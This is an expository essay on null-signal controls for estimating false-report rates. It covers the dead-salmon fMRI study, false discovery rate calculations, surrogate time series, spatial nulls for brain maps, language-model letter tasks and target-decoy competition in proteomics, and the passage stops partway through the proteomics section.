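# Null-Signal Controls: Estimating How Often a System Reports Structure That Is Not There

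## What a null input measures and what it leaves out

A null-signal control tests a system that looks for patterns in data, such as a statistical analysis, an AI model, or a chain of programs and people. The tester gives the system inputs that resemble its usual ones but do not contain the pattern, and counts how often it reports the pattern anyway. Every such report is false, whereas nobody knows which reports are false when the system runs on ordinary data. Experimental scientists have long run checks of this kind, called negative controls.

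*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known case, a functional MRI scan of a dead salmon. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. During the scan, the researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis then divided the scan into small boxes, called voxels, and compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. It flagged 16 of 8,064 voxels at p < 0.001, a threshold that a voxel with no real change should cross about once in a thousand tests. Several of the 16 were clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity.

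A thousandth of 8,064 is about eight, so chance alone was likely to flag a few voxels. The software also blurs the image slightly before testing, so neighbouring voxels tend to cross the threshold together. The researchers repeated the comparison with two corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the probability of any false positive across all the tests (the familywise error rate), and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged voxels. Neither correction left any voxels flagged, even with the limit loosened to 25%. Many researchers at the time skipped this step. In their later journal article, Bennett and colleagues found corrections in only 193 of the 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant type in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*.

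*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any run of a full analysis on a system that contains no relevant mechanism. It treats the cases that a multiple-comparison correction removes as the easy ones. In the harder cases, the reported effect exceeds chance but is not large compared with what the same analysis finds in a network with random weights.

The *system under test* is the model, agent or analysis pipeline whose false reports the tester counts. The *target structure* is what the system is meant to detect, which for the salmon was a change in blood oxygen that followed the photographs. A *null input* is one that the tester builds or chooses so that the target structure is absent. *Surface statistics* are measurable properties that an input has whether or not the target structure is present, such as its length, the spread of its values, or the correlations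 between neighbouring points. A *matched null* is a null input that shares specified surface statistics with the real inputs.

The word "stated" matters because a null input never shares every property of a real one. The salmon's scan was subject to the same electronic noise and software blurring as a human's, but the salmon had no heartbeat, didn't breathe and didn't move.

### From null reports to false discoveries

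The *null report rate* is the share of null inputs on which a system reports the target structure. Users usually want to know what share of the system's reports on real inputs are false. The expected value of that share is the *false discovery rate*, which can be many times larger than the null report rate.

To get from one to the other, suppose that a share *b* of the real inputs contain the target structure (the *base rate*), that the system detects it in a share *d* of those, and that it reports the structure in a share *f* of the inputs that lack it. Among *N* real inputs, *bN* have the structure and yield *dbN* true reports. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* yield *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the false reports by all reports gives

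false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*).

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives the standard worked example. There are 1,000 inputs (candidate drugs in the paper), and 10% of them have the structure. The system detects 80% of those, which makes 80 true reports. The other 900 inputs have no structure, and at a null report rate of 5% they produce 45 false reports. So 45 of the 125 reports are false, a false discovery rate of 36%. If half the inputs had the structure and the other rates stayed the same, there would be 400 true reports and 25 false ones, a false discovery rate of about 6%. The table adds some of Colquhoun's other cases, scaled to 1,000 inputs, with the same 5% null report rate.

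| Base rate | Detection rate | True reports | False reports | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 25 | 20% |

A tester who ran only null inputs would see no difference between these five systems, so the base rate remains open to dispute. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a comment by Loiselle and Ramchandra, objects that a base rate of 10% assumes scientists guess right only one time in ten. If 55% of their hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate falls to about 5%. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different base rates, and null inputs can't show which is right. A tester who doesn't know the base rate can still calculate an upper limit on the false discovery rate by dividing the null report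 rate by the rate of reports on real inputs. In the main example, dividing 5% by 12.5% gives a limit of 40%, and the true rate is 36%. Decoy counts in protein chemistry rely on the same reasoning.

The term "false discovery rate" has caused trouble. One of the corrections that removed the apparent brain activity from the salmon scan also limits a rate with this name and definition, but it works on the many p-values of a single experiment. When an experiment has only one test, the correction returns the ordinary p-value and ignores the base rate. Colquhoun conceded in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) that a different term might have been wiser.

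Written as odds, the ratio of true to false reports equals *b*/(1 − *b*) multiplied by *d*/*f*. In the main example that is 1/9 times 16, or 16 true reports for every 9 false ones. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases its account of generative AI on *d*/*f*, the likelihood ratio. In a reasonably powerful study *d* is already close to 1, so nearly all changes in this ratio come from changes in *f*. If *f* rises to equal *d*, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a report does not change the odds set by the base rate.

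They argue that generative models raise *f* by design, because their training rewards output that people find plausible. Their main case is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. In their example, a reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time when it carries information from the brain and 90% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so realistic reconstructions are almost no evidence that the software is recovering information from the brain. These percentages are illustrative, but a null-signal control is designed to measure rates like the 90%.

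### What zero false reports proves

Testers often run a modest number of null inputs and see no false reports, but this doesn't show that the null report rate is zero. The usual error bar doesn't reflect the remaining uncertainty. Its width is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed share of false reports and *n* is the number of null inputs, so the width is zero when *p* = 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists this among the reasons to avoid that error bar in small evaluations of language models, and recommends either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

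If the true rate of false reports is *u*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. When none are seen, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *u* at which this probability falls to 5%, which is *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For *n* = 100, the bound is 2.95%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest, and warned against concluding that such a treatment is harmless.

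In the main example, where the base rate is 10% and the detection rate is 80%, a false positive rate of 3% would produce about 27 false reports for every 80 true ones. A system that makes no false reports on 100 null inputs could therefore still be wrong in a quarter of its reports. At a base rate of 1%, more than three quarters of its reports could be false. To show with the same 95% confidence that the false discovery rate in the main example is below 5%, the tester would need about 640 null inputs with no false reports.

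The formula also assumes independent trials, but the inputs in AI evaluations are often not independent. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests in which several questions share one passage, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Null inputs cluster in the same way when a tester generates them from templates. If 100 null inputs consist of ten variants of each of ten templates, and variants of one template always draw the same response, the effective *n* is 10 and the upper bound is 26%.

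### The assumption behind the estimate

In the formula, *f* stands for the rate of false reports on real inputs that lack the target structure. Nobody can measure that directly, because nobody knows which real inputs those are. The tester measures the rate on null inputs and uses it instead. Everything then depends on one assumption: the system must report the target structure as often on null inputs as on real inputs that lack it. (Statisticians often work with a stricter condition, exchangeability, under which swapping real and null inputs would leave their joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis were true.)

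Epidemiologists rely on a similar assumption when they look for bias in studies of drugs and diseases. In *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026), Bots, Schultze and colleagues give two conditions for a valid control: it has no causal link to the exposure or outcome in question, and it is open to the same sources of bias. Researchers can argue that the bias is shared but cannot test this. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, where only 4.3% of the papers explained why the bias should be the same.

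The assumption requires that null inputs lack the target structure but contain everything else that triggers false reports, and that the tester run the same procedure on them as on real inputs.

A null input that still carries some of the target structure is a *contaminated null*. The system may correctly detect that structure, but the tester will score the detection as a false report, which makes the estimate too high. In the main example, if just one null input in twenty is contaminated, the measured null report rate rises from 5% to 8.75%, and the estimated false discovery rate rises from 36% to about 50%.

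An *under-matched null* lacks the target structure but also differs from the real inputs in some other way that affects false reports. Usually it lacks something that triggers them, so the estimate comes out too low. The salmon is an under-matched null if it stands in for a living person, because a living brain's signal contains traces of heartbeat and breathing that can produce false positives of their own. *Cluster failure* (2016) used a closer match. It took scans of real people at rest and analysed them as though the people had been doing a task. Across 3 million such group analyses, the common methods for testing whole clusters of voxels failed to hold their error rate to the stated 5%, even though they already corrected for multiple comparisons. The salmon study could not have exposed this problem because it used a single dead fish and a voxel-by-voxel correction.

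Mismatch can also make the estimate too high, if a null input contains some oddity that sets off false reports which real inputs would never provoke. Or the oddity may make the input so plainly meaningless that an AI model declines to interpret it, and the estimate is again too low. Two mismatches may also cancel. *Negative controls*, a 2023 paper on the concepts and caveats of such controls, raises this danger for opposing biases in epidemiology, where a control can show no sign of bias even though the bias is still there.

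Contamination can be hard to tell from good matching. Critics of *Cluster failure* pointed out that its imaginary task had the same timetable for every subject, so the flagged clusters might reflect something the resting people really did in common. The same three researchers, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, replied in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) by giving each subject a different random timetable, and the false positive rates did not fall. In the scans from one site, Oulu, even a method that makes far fewer assumptions about the data still reported too many activations. The rates there fell to the advertised level only after the researchers trained a noise-removal program on the Oulu scans themselves.

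Whether the Oulu scans were bad null inputs depends on the target structure. If the target is a response to the task, bodily noise belongs in the null because real task scans contain it too. If the target is any signal that subjects share, the same noise is contamination. Eklund and colleagues note that real data include kinds of noise nobody would think to simulate, while simulated data let the researcher control every property. I think the choice between them should follow from how the tester defined the target structure, and that definition has to come before the scan.

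The third requirement, an identical procedure, is the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent analyses of each real dataset and reports the best, while the tester runs only one on each null dataset. At 5% per analysis, the chance of at least one false report in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, but the tester records 5%. If 10% of the real datasets contain an effect, about 85% of the analyst's reports would be false even if the analyst never missed a real effect. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want the control to go through the whole analysis, including the rule for choosing which result to report. The estimate can also be too high, for example if a human reviewer weeds out doubtful reports on real inputs but not on null ones.

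### Random strings that match in one respect

The matching requirement is hard to meet with text, for example. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do worse on strings that are not words, using small letter tasks such as counting characters or recognising a palindrome. For each English word, they drew a random string of the same length from the letters a to z, so that length could not explain a difference in accuracy.

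The match held for single words. For another task, extracting a passage from a long document, the researchers matched only the number of words, at 200 to 500 per document. The English documents were Wikipedia excerpts, which contain many short words like "of" and "the". The random documents used strings with the lengths of dictionary words, which tend to be longer. As a result, the random documents averaged 3,593 characters and the English ones 2,128.

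Even single English words and random strings differed in how they were split into tokens, the chunks of text that language models read, which often span several letters. English words had 3.169 characters per token and random strings had 1.892, because a common letter sequence gets its own token and a random one seldom does. The models' accuracy differed significantly between English and random strings in 25 of 197 comparisons, and in 23 of those 25 it was higher on the random strings. Larni and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random strings' shorter tokens, which hide fewer letters.

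SyntaxBench compares accuracy and is not a null-signal control, but using meaningless text as a null input involves the same choice. A string of uniformly random letters can match an English passage in number of characters or number of tokens, but not both.

### Why a clean null result needs a positive control

A system that never reports anything passes every null test, and so does one whose threshold is so strict that it misses most of the structure present. To check that a system can detect the target structure, a tester can use a *positive control*, an input in which that structure has been planted at a known strength.

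The palindrome task in SyntaxBench includes both null inputs (ordinary English words) and positive controls (palindromes). Without worked examples in its prompt, Gemma4-31B never called an ordinary word a palindrome, but it recognised only 68.5% of the palindromes. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, was right about 96.5% of the ordinary words and 43% of the palindromes. Both models would look excellent if they were judged only on the null inputs.

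Positive controls also supply the detection rate, *d*, which the formula needs and null inputs cannot provide. In the table above, at a base rate of 10%, a drop in *d* from 80% to 20% raises the false discovery rate from 36% to 69%, with no change in the null report rate. Raising the threshold to fix a bad null result can also lower *d*. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers left their brain scans uncorrected because they feared losing real findings along with the false ones, and the strictest corrections do discard real signal.

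How strongly to plant the structure is a matter of judgement. Almost any system will find an enormous effect, so it is more informative to test a range of strengths and see where detection begins to fail. Epidemiologists sometimes turn negative controls into positive ones. As Bots and colleagues describe, they take an outcome that a drug does not cause and double its incidence in the data to imitate a drug that doubles the risk. The method assumes that the artificial cases have the same measurement error as natural ones. Planted structure generally requires a similar assumption. If it is easier to detect than natural structure, *d* will be too high and the estimated false discovery rate too low.

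## Surrogate time series: matching the spectrum and the distribution of values

A control can match a time series much more closely than random letters can match an English passage. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, and a few mathematical operations can scramble it while preserving chosen properties. Physicists call the scrambled copies *surrogates*. James Theiler and colleagues introduced the method of surrogate data in 1992, when many researchers were looking for chaos in heartbeats, brain recordings and the climate. Some of the algorithms then in use reported chaos in series that had only ordinary correlation between successive values.

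The target structure is anything beyond linear correlation. In a linear process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and random shocks. In a nonlinear process, the effect of an earlier value can depend on its size, as in an animal population that grows while it is small and crashes once it is large.

*Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000), a review of the method, begins with a series that stays near zero for long stretches and then breaks into tall spikes. A biologist who recorded it might suspect a large group of neurons that synchronises now and then. In fact two lines of arithmetic produced it:

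*x*ₙ = 0.9*x*ₙ₋₁ + *η*ₙ

*s*ₙ = *αx*ₙ³

Here *η*ₙ is a random shock from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and *α* only sets the scale. The process *x* is linear, and the recorded series *s* is its cube. Cubing turns 0.5 into 0.125 but 3 into 27, so ordinary fluctuations become spikes. Surrogates that keep the recorded values and their linear correlations show the same kind of bursts, so the bursts can be explained without synchronising neurons. Schreiber and Schmitz describe the method's aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out.

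### What each kind of surrogate keeps

Each kind of surrogate keeps some properties of the real series and randomises the rest. The properties it keeps define the null hypothesis being tested.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | The values | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Phase-randomised | The power spectrum | A stationary Gaussian linear process |
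| Amplitude-adjusted | The values, and roughly the spectrum | A stationary Gaussian linear process, recorded through a fixed distortion |
| Iterative | The values, and the spectrum much more closely | The same as for amplitude-adjusted surrogates |

A random shuffle destroys all order in time. If the real series has correlations that its shuffles lack, its values are not independent. This rarely tells us anything new, because we usually already know that the values are related, as tomorrow's temperature is to today's.

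Phase randomisation keeps the linear correlations. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which fixes where the peaks of the wave fall. The squared amplitudes form the *power spectrum*, which gives the share of the variation at each frequency. It carries the same information as the autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted in time. As Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, explain, either one fully describes a Gaussian linear process that is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. So the tester keeps every amplitude |*S*ₖ|, draws each phase *φ*ₖ at random between 0 and 2π, and adds the waves up again:

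surrogate value at time *n* = (1/√*N*) Σₖ |*S*ₖ| exp(*iφ*ₖ − 2π*ikn*/*N*),

where *N* is the length of the series. (The phases at positive and negative frequencies must be opposite, so that the result is a series of real numbers.)

A sum of many waves with random phases has a nearly Gaussian distribution of values. Phase-randomised surrogates of the bursting series would therefore have no bursts, and the test would reject the null hypothesis only because the measurements had been cubed. Real recordings often have the same problem. Intervals between heartbeats, for example, cannot be exactly Gaussian because they are never negative.

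Theiler and colleagues dealt with this by allowing for a distortion in the measurement. To make their *amplitude-adjusted* surrogates, the tester first replaces the recorded values with Gaussian random numbers in the same rank order, so that the largest number stands where the largest value stood. The tester then randomises the phases of this Gaussian series, and finally puts the original values back in the rank order of the randomised series. The surrogate contains exactly the recorded values, in an order that should give the right spectrum.

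Amplitude-adjusted surrogates match the original spectrum for very long series, but often not for short or strongly correlated ones. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, showed this with the breathing of a patient with sleep apnoea, sampled every half second for 4,096 samples, or about 34 minutes. The 19 surrogates they made had too little power at the main breathing rhythm and too much at lower and higher frequencies. This happens because the first step tries to undo an unknown distortion using a finite sample. The errors in that estimate are almost independent from one moment to the next, so they flatten the spectrum as added white noise would, since white noise has equal power at every frequency.

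The 1996 paper's remedy is to correct the spectrum and the values in turn:

1. Store the recorded values in order of size, and store the Fourier amplitudes of the recorded series.
2. Shuffle the recorded values at random. This is the starting series.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the current series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases, and transform back. The spectrum is now right, but the values have shifted a little.
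4. Replace the smallest value in the result with the smallest stored value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The values are now right, but the spectrum has shifted a little.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order of the values stops changing, or until the error in the spectrum is small enough.

The procedure eventually stops because the correction in step 3 becomes too small to change any value's rank. Some error remains, and Schreiber and Schmitz did not expect any finite surrogate to match both properties exactly, apart from trivial copies such as the original series started at a different point. In their trials on a cubed linear process, the relative spectral error was about 0.2 for a random shuffle. It fell roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, then levelled off at a value that was smaller for longer series. With amplitude-adjusted surrogates, the error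 never fell below 0.015, however long the series.

### Exchangeability and the rank test

The tester chooses a statistic that is sensitive to nonlinear structure and computes it for the real series and for every surrogate. A common choice is the error of a simple forecast, in which the tester predicts each value by averaging the values that followed similar stretches elsewhere in the series. If the real series has nonlinear regularities that the surrogates lack, its forecast error should be smaller than theirs.

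There is no general formula for how much a statistic such as forecast error varies by chance, and its distribution is often not a bell curve. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore advise against counting how many standard deviations the real series lies from the surrogates. They follow Theiler and colleagues in using only ranks. This test depends on exchangeability, which means that the real series is interchangeable with any surrogate if the null hypothesis is true. With 19 surrogates and a true null hypothesis, each of the 20 series is equally likely to have the smallest forecast error. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis only when the real series has the smallest error will therefore reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time.

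A one-sided test with a false rejection rate of *a* needs 1/*a* − 1 surrogates. If the test rejects when the real series has either the largest or the smallest value of the test statistic, it needs 2/*a* − 1, which is 39 for a rate of 5%. Extra surrogates improve the chance of detecting real structure, but the test is valid without them.

If the values are independent draws, shuffling satisfies exchangeability exactly, because all orderings are equally likely, including the one that occurred. The argument for phase randomisation is similar, since the phases of a stationary Gaussian series are random, apart from effects at its two ends. Series simulated from a linear model fitted to the data are not exchangeable with the real one. The fit places the real series near the centre of what the model produces, and the simulated series scatter around it, so the test rejects too rarely.

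Exchangeability is also why the tester has to choose the forecast method without consulting the real series. If the tester tunes the method until it forecasts the real series well and then applies it to the surrogates, the real series gets an advantage that no surrogate had. This violates the third requirement on a null, that real and null inputs go through an identical procedure. A tester with several recordings can tune the method on some and run the test on the others.

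Schreiber and Schmitz (1996) measured how the flattened spectrum affects the error rate. They generated strongly correlated linear series of 2,048 points and mildly distorted the values, so the null hypothesis was true and every rejection was a false positive. They ran 300 tests with 19 surrogates each. With amplitude-adjusted surrogates, the test rejected the null hypothesis 66% of the time instead of 5%. The surrogates' flatter spectrum made them harder to forecast, so the real series had the smallest forecasting error far too often. At that rate, a rejection multiplies the odds of nonlinearity by at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5, while a test that kept to 5% could multiply them by up to 20. Iterative surrogates reduced the rate to 5% after about seven rounds.

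The strong correlations make this an extreme case, but iterative surrogates can also fail on difficult data. The review describes 200 iterative surrogates that Schreiber and Schmitz made for a highly correlated linear process with a stronger distortion. As the rounds went on, the surrogates' correlation between neighbouring values moved closer to that of the real series, but the spread among the surrogates also shrank, so the real series stayed more than two standard deviations away. A sensitive test could reject the null hypothesis because of this tiny difference. Dimitris Kugiumtzis, who pointed out the danger, suggested running the test first with a purely linear quantity. If the real series differs significantly from the surrogates on a property they are supposed to share, the match is not good enough.

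### What a rejection leaves open

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that a system is linear. Schreiber and Schmitz tested the Southern Oscillation Index, a monthly climate series that ran from 1866 to 1994, against 99 surrogates. The forecast error of the real series did not stand out from those of the surrogates. Climate physics is certainly nonlinear, and they thought the most likely explanation was that one monthly series captures too little of the physics for the nonlinearity to show. The forecast method may also have been insensitive to the kind of nonlinearity present. A positive control with planted nonlinearity could have checked this.

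A rejection is also ambiguous, because the null hypothesis combines several assumptions. The underlying process is assumed to be linear and stationary, with Gaussian shocks, and the instrument is assumed to distort each value separately, in a way that could in principle be reversed. The test can reject the null hypothesis when any of these assumptions is false. For example, if an instrument mixes neighbouring moments and records *x*ₙ²*x*ₙ₋₁, the test can correctly reject the null hypothesis even though *x* is linear.

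A rejection can also occur because the Fourier transform treats a recording as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal. If the first and last values are far apart, the signal jumps where one cycle meets the next. Phase randomisation spreads the power of that jump across the whole surrogate as high-frequency jitter, which the real series does not have. In the review's 1,500-point example, the jump made up only 0.45% of the total power, but the jitter was visible to the naked eye. Schreiber and Schmitz removed it by shortening the series to 1,350 points whose first and last values nearly matched.

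Stationarity is the assumption most likely to fail in recordings of living things, because they drift. In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer measured how much drift it takes to cause a rejection of the null hypothesis. Timmer started with a linear, stationary process that oscillates with an average period of 10 time steps, then slowly varied the amplitude of the oscillations over a cycle of 250 steps and compared the result with 50 surrogates of 8,192 points each. The test quantity was a version of the correlation dimension, an estimate of a system's complexity that researchers often used as evidence of chaos.

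With no modulation, the result stayed within the range expected by chance. When the oscillations varied in size by 10% or 20% either way, the result was on the border of significance at the 5% level. At 30%, the test clearly rejected the null hypothesis, although the change was hardly visible in a plot and left the power spectrum looking the same. In a second experiment, Timmer held the variance constant and varied the period. Varying it by 15%, from 8.5 to 11.5 steps, was enough for a clear rejection. Both results depended on analyzing enough successive values at once to capture the oscillation.

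The computation was too slow for Timmer to repeat on a thousand series at each setting, so these figures measure how far individual series lay from their surrogates, not how often the test rejects the null hypothesis for such series. Repeats with other random series gave qualitatively similar results.

Whether these rejections are false depends on the target structure. If the target is any departure from a stationary linear process, Timmer's modulated series contain it and the rejections are correct. If the target is nonlinear dynamics, the rejections are false alarms, and the surrogates are under-matched nulls because phase randomisation spreads the variation evenly over the recording. Researchers who applied the method to heart rates, breathing or the brain's electrical activity were usually interested in the dynamics. A 30% change in amplitude is not unusual in such recordings, so a rejection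 alone is weak evidence of chaos.

### Shuffled brain maps

A brain map assigns a value to each region of the brain, such as its thickness, the density of a receptor or the activity of a gene. Researchers often correlate two maps to test whether the features are related. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar values, as successive points in a time series do, so two unrelated maps can easily correlate by chance.

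The simplest null input is a random shuffle of one map's values across regions, which keeps the values but removes the smoothness. At the smoothness of real brain maps, this shuffle gives a false positive rate of 60–70% in a test meant to give 5%. That widely repeated figure comes from *Null map performance*, a benchmark in the documentation of NiSpace, a Python toolbox for comparing brain maps. NiSpace's developers ran the benchmark in July 2026, following the design of a 2021 study by Markello and Misic in *NeuroImage*. At each of several levels of smoothness, they took 500 pairs of independently generated random maps, shuffled one map of each pair 1,000 times, and counted how often the original correlation was significant at 5%. Allowing for chance, a valid test would have given a rate between 3.1% and 6.9%.

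The rate is so high because shuffling sets the threshold for significance too low. With 200 regions, the correlations between one map and shuffled copies of another have a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07, so any correlation beyond about ±0.14 counts as significant. But NiSpace's developers estimate that a smooth map contains only about as much information as 10 independent regions, however finely one divides the brain. If so, correlations between unrelated smooth maps have a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, and roughly 66% of them fall beyond ±0.14. Dividing the brain into more regions makes this worse because it lowers the threshold without adding information.

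The error can grow when the analysis has further stages. Many studies take the genes whose activity best matches a brain map and ask which functional categories they belong to. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, ran the standard version of this analysis on random brain maps. On average, false associations with gene categories were over 500 times as frequent as they should have been. Published studies also tended to report the categories with the highest false positive rates most often, which suggests that some of their findings are artefacts.

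### Building the nuisance into the null

Researchers have dealt with both drift and smoothness by requiring surrogates to preserve them too. In 1997, Daniel Kaplan proposed a version of the test for drifting time series that works on segments of the recording. A short enough segment is nearly stationary, so surrogates built segment by segment can keep the slow changes. The segment length is hard to choose, however. In Timmer's series, a segment of 50 steps covers a fifth of the modulation cycle but only about five oscillations, which provide little data for estimating a spectrum. The two ends of each segment also may not match.

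Schreiber and Schmitz describe a more flexible method. It shuffles the series, then swaps pairs of values. It accepts every swap that brings the surrogate closer to a list of required properties, and occasionally accepts one that does not, to avoid getting stuck. They applied it to 1,500 daily returns of a German bond future, a series with calm and turbulent periods, and required the surrogates to have the same local mean and variance as the real series in a moving window. Changing volatility would then not explain any remaining difference. The method can be slow. One surrogate for another difficult series of 1,500 points took six hours on a late-1990s PC. The results are also harder to interpret, because a list of required properties seldom corresponds to a definite class of processes that the test could rule out. Adding required properties also makes the surrogates more like the real series,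 so the test detects less, although it remains valid.

For brain maps, the most widely used null is the *spin test*. It projects the folded surface of the brain onto a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random angle and projects the values back, so that values keep their neighbours but land on different regions. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the projection stretches some distances and shrinks others, which can raise the false positive rate. The rate was 5% for random maps generated directly on a sphere, but for maps generated on the brain's surface it rose with smoothness. When they discarded the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most, the rate fell to about 5%. They could find that cut-off because they knew their simulated maps were unrelated, and they warn that it may not carry over to other data. With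 stricter cut-offs the rate fell below 5%, possibly because the remaining rotations left the map too close to its original position.

Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, used a different method, implemented in software called BrainSMASH. It shuffles the map, then restores the smoothness by averaging each value with those of nearby regions, rescaling the result and adding random noise. It sets the amounts of smoothing, rescaling and noise by matching the original map's *variogram*, which plots half the average squared difference between two regions' values against the distance between them. The fit uses only the shortest quarter of all distances, on the grounds that spatial correlation is mainly local. Unlike the spin test, this method also works for structures deep in the brain.

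That assumption may lead to many false positives for very smooth maps. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, tested BrainSMASH on pairs of unrelated simulated maps. Its false positive rate was 29.2% at a smoothness near the upper end of what NiSpace's developers consider typical of real data, and 36.3% on still smoother maps. The spin test's rates on the same maps were 7.4% and 12.3%. Koussis and colleagues noticed that the BrainSMASH surrogates looked noisier than the originals and had lost smoothness over long distances. This resembles the fault in the amplitude-adjusted breathing surrogates, whose spectra were also too flat.

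Their own method, *eigenstrapping*, is the closest counterpart of phase randomisation. It represents a map as a sum of wave patterns on the brain's surface, from coarse to fine, and randomly rotates the patterns within groups of similar wavelength. This preserves the strength of the variation at each scale but changes its locations. The false positive rate was between 2.1% and 5.6% at every level of smoothness they tried. Its inventors ran this benchmark and set the number of wave patterns according to the average smoothness of the simulated maps. For the smoothest maps, that left between three and eight patterns, and the method then missed many real correlations.

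The choice of null can determine whether a correlation is significant. Koussis and colleagues correlated a map of the main pattern in gene activity with a map summarising which brain areas are active in different mental tasks. The *p*-value was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. Given the error rates in the simulations, the BrainSMASH value looks the least trustworthy.

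Nulls that preserve smoothness can also produce too many false positives when the real maps are not smooth. In NiSpace's benchmark, the spatial nulls exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate on white-noise maps, for which a plain shuffle is correct. The toolbox's default method came close to 5% at realistic smoothness, but every method in the benchmark performed worse on extremely smooth maps. Testers therefore need to measure the smoothness of the real maps before choosing a null.

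Rejecting even a well-matched spatial null does not identify the cause of the rejection, as with Timmer's drifting series. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked out what several of these tests compare in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*. The spin test and BrainSMASH average each feature's map across a group and test whether the two averages line up. Another common test, SPICE, keeps individual people's maps and tests whether two maps from the same person are more alike than two maps from different people. For example, brain thickness and folding could line up in the group averages even if a person's own two maps matched no better than maps from two different people. The spin test could then reject its null hypothesis while SPICE did not, and both results would be correct.

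## Decoy proteins and knockoff variables: from null hits to a false discovery rate

A surrogate test checks whether a single series differs from its scrambled copies. A laboratory that identifies proteins must answer tens of thousands of questions in one experiment, and it can accept some wrong answers if it knows roughly how many there are. Protein chemists estimate that number by mixing null inputs with the real ones and making the two compete.

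Researchers first cut the proteins in a sample into short chains of amino acids, called *peptides*. A mass spectrometer weighs each peptide, breaks it apart and weighs the fragments, producing a list of fragment masses called a *spectrum*. A search program then looks up every peptide of about the right mass in a database, predicts its spectrum, and picks the peptide whose predicted spectrum best fits the measured one. It picks a best match even when the spectrum is mostly noise or the right peptide is missing from the database, so many of its matches are wrong.

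In *target-decoy competition*, which Elias and Gygi introduced in 2007, the database contains real sequences, called targets, and an equal number of *decoys*, which are real sequences reversed or shuffled. (The target structure, in the sense used so far, is a correct match between a spectrum and a peptide.) A decoy made by shuffling a peptide has the same amino acids and therefore the same mass, but any match to it is wrong because the sample does not contain it. For each spectrum, the program keeps only the best-scoring match, whether target or decoy.

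The method rests on the *equal-chance assumption*: a wrong match must be as likely to land on a target as on a decoy. If so, the decoys that score above a threshold stand in for the wrong targets that nobody can see. With *D* decoys and *T* targets above the threshold, the researcher throws away the decoys, reports the targets, and estimates

false discovery rate = (*D* + 1) / *T*.

With 99 decoys and 10,000 targets, the estimate is (99 + 1)/10,000, or 1%. About 100 of the reported targets should be wrong, but the count can't be used to identify them. Each wrong match is equally likely to be to a target or a decoy, so the true number could easily be 85 or 115.

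### Why the formula adds one

The obvious estimate of the false discovery rate is *D*/*T*, which is good enough when the threshold is fixed in advance. He, Fu and colleagues (2015) proved in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate* that, for such a threshold, *D*/*T* does not understate the rate on average. But researchers usually choose the threshold after seeing the results, taking the loosest one that keeps the estimate below, say, 1%.

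He and colleagues give a simple case where this goes wrong, in which a researcher searches the wrong database and every match is false. Half the time, the highest-scoring match will be a target. If the threshold is just below that match, one target and no decoys pass, so the estimate is 0/1 and the researcher reports a false discovery. Because this happens half the time, the true false discovery rate is at least 50%, although the researcher claimed 1%. Adding one to the decoy count changes the estimate to 1/1, or 100%. With this correction, a researcher needs at least 100 targets above the threshold to claim 1%, even if no decoys score that high.

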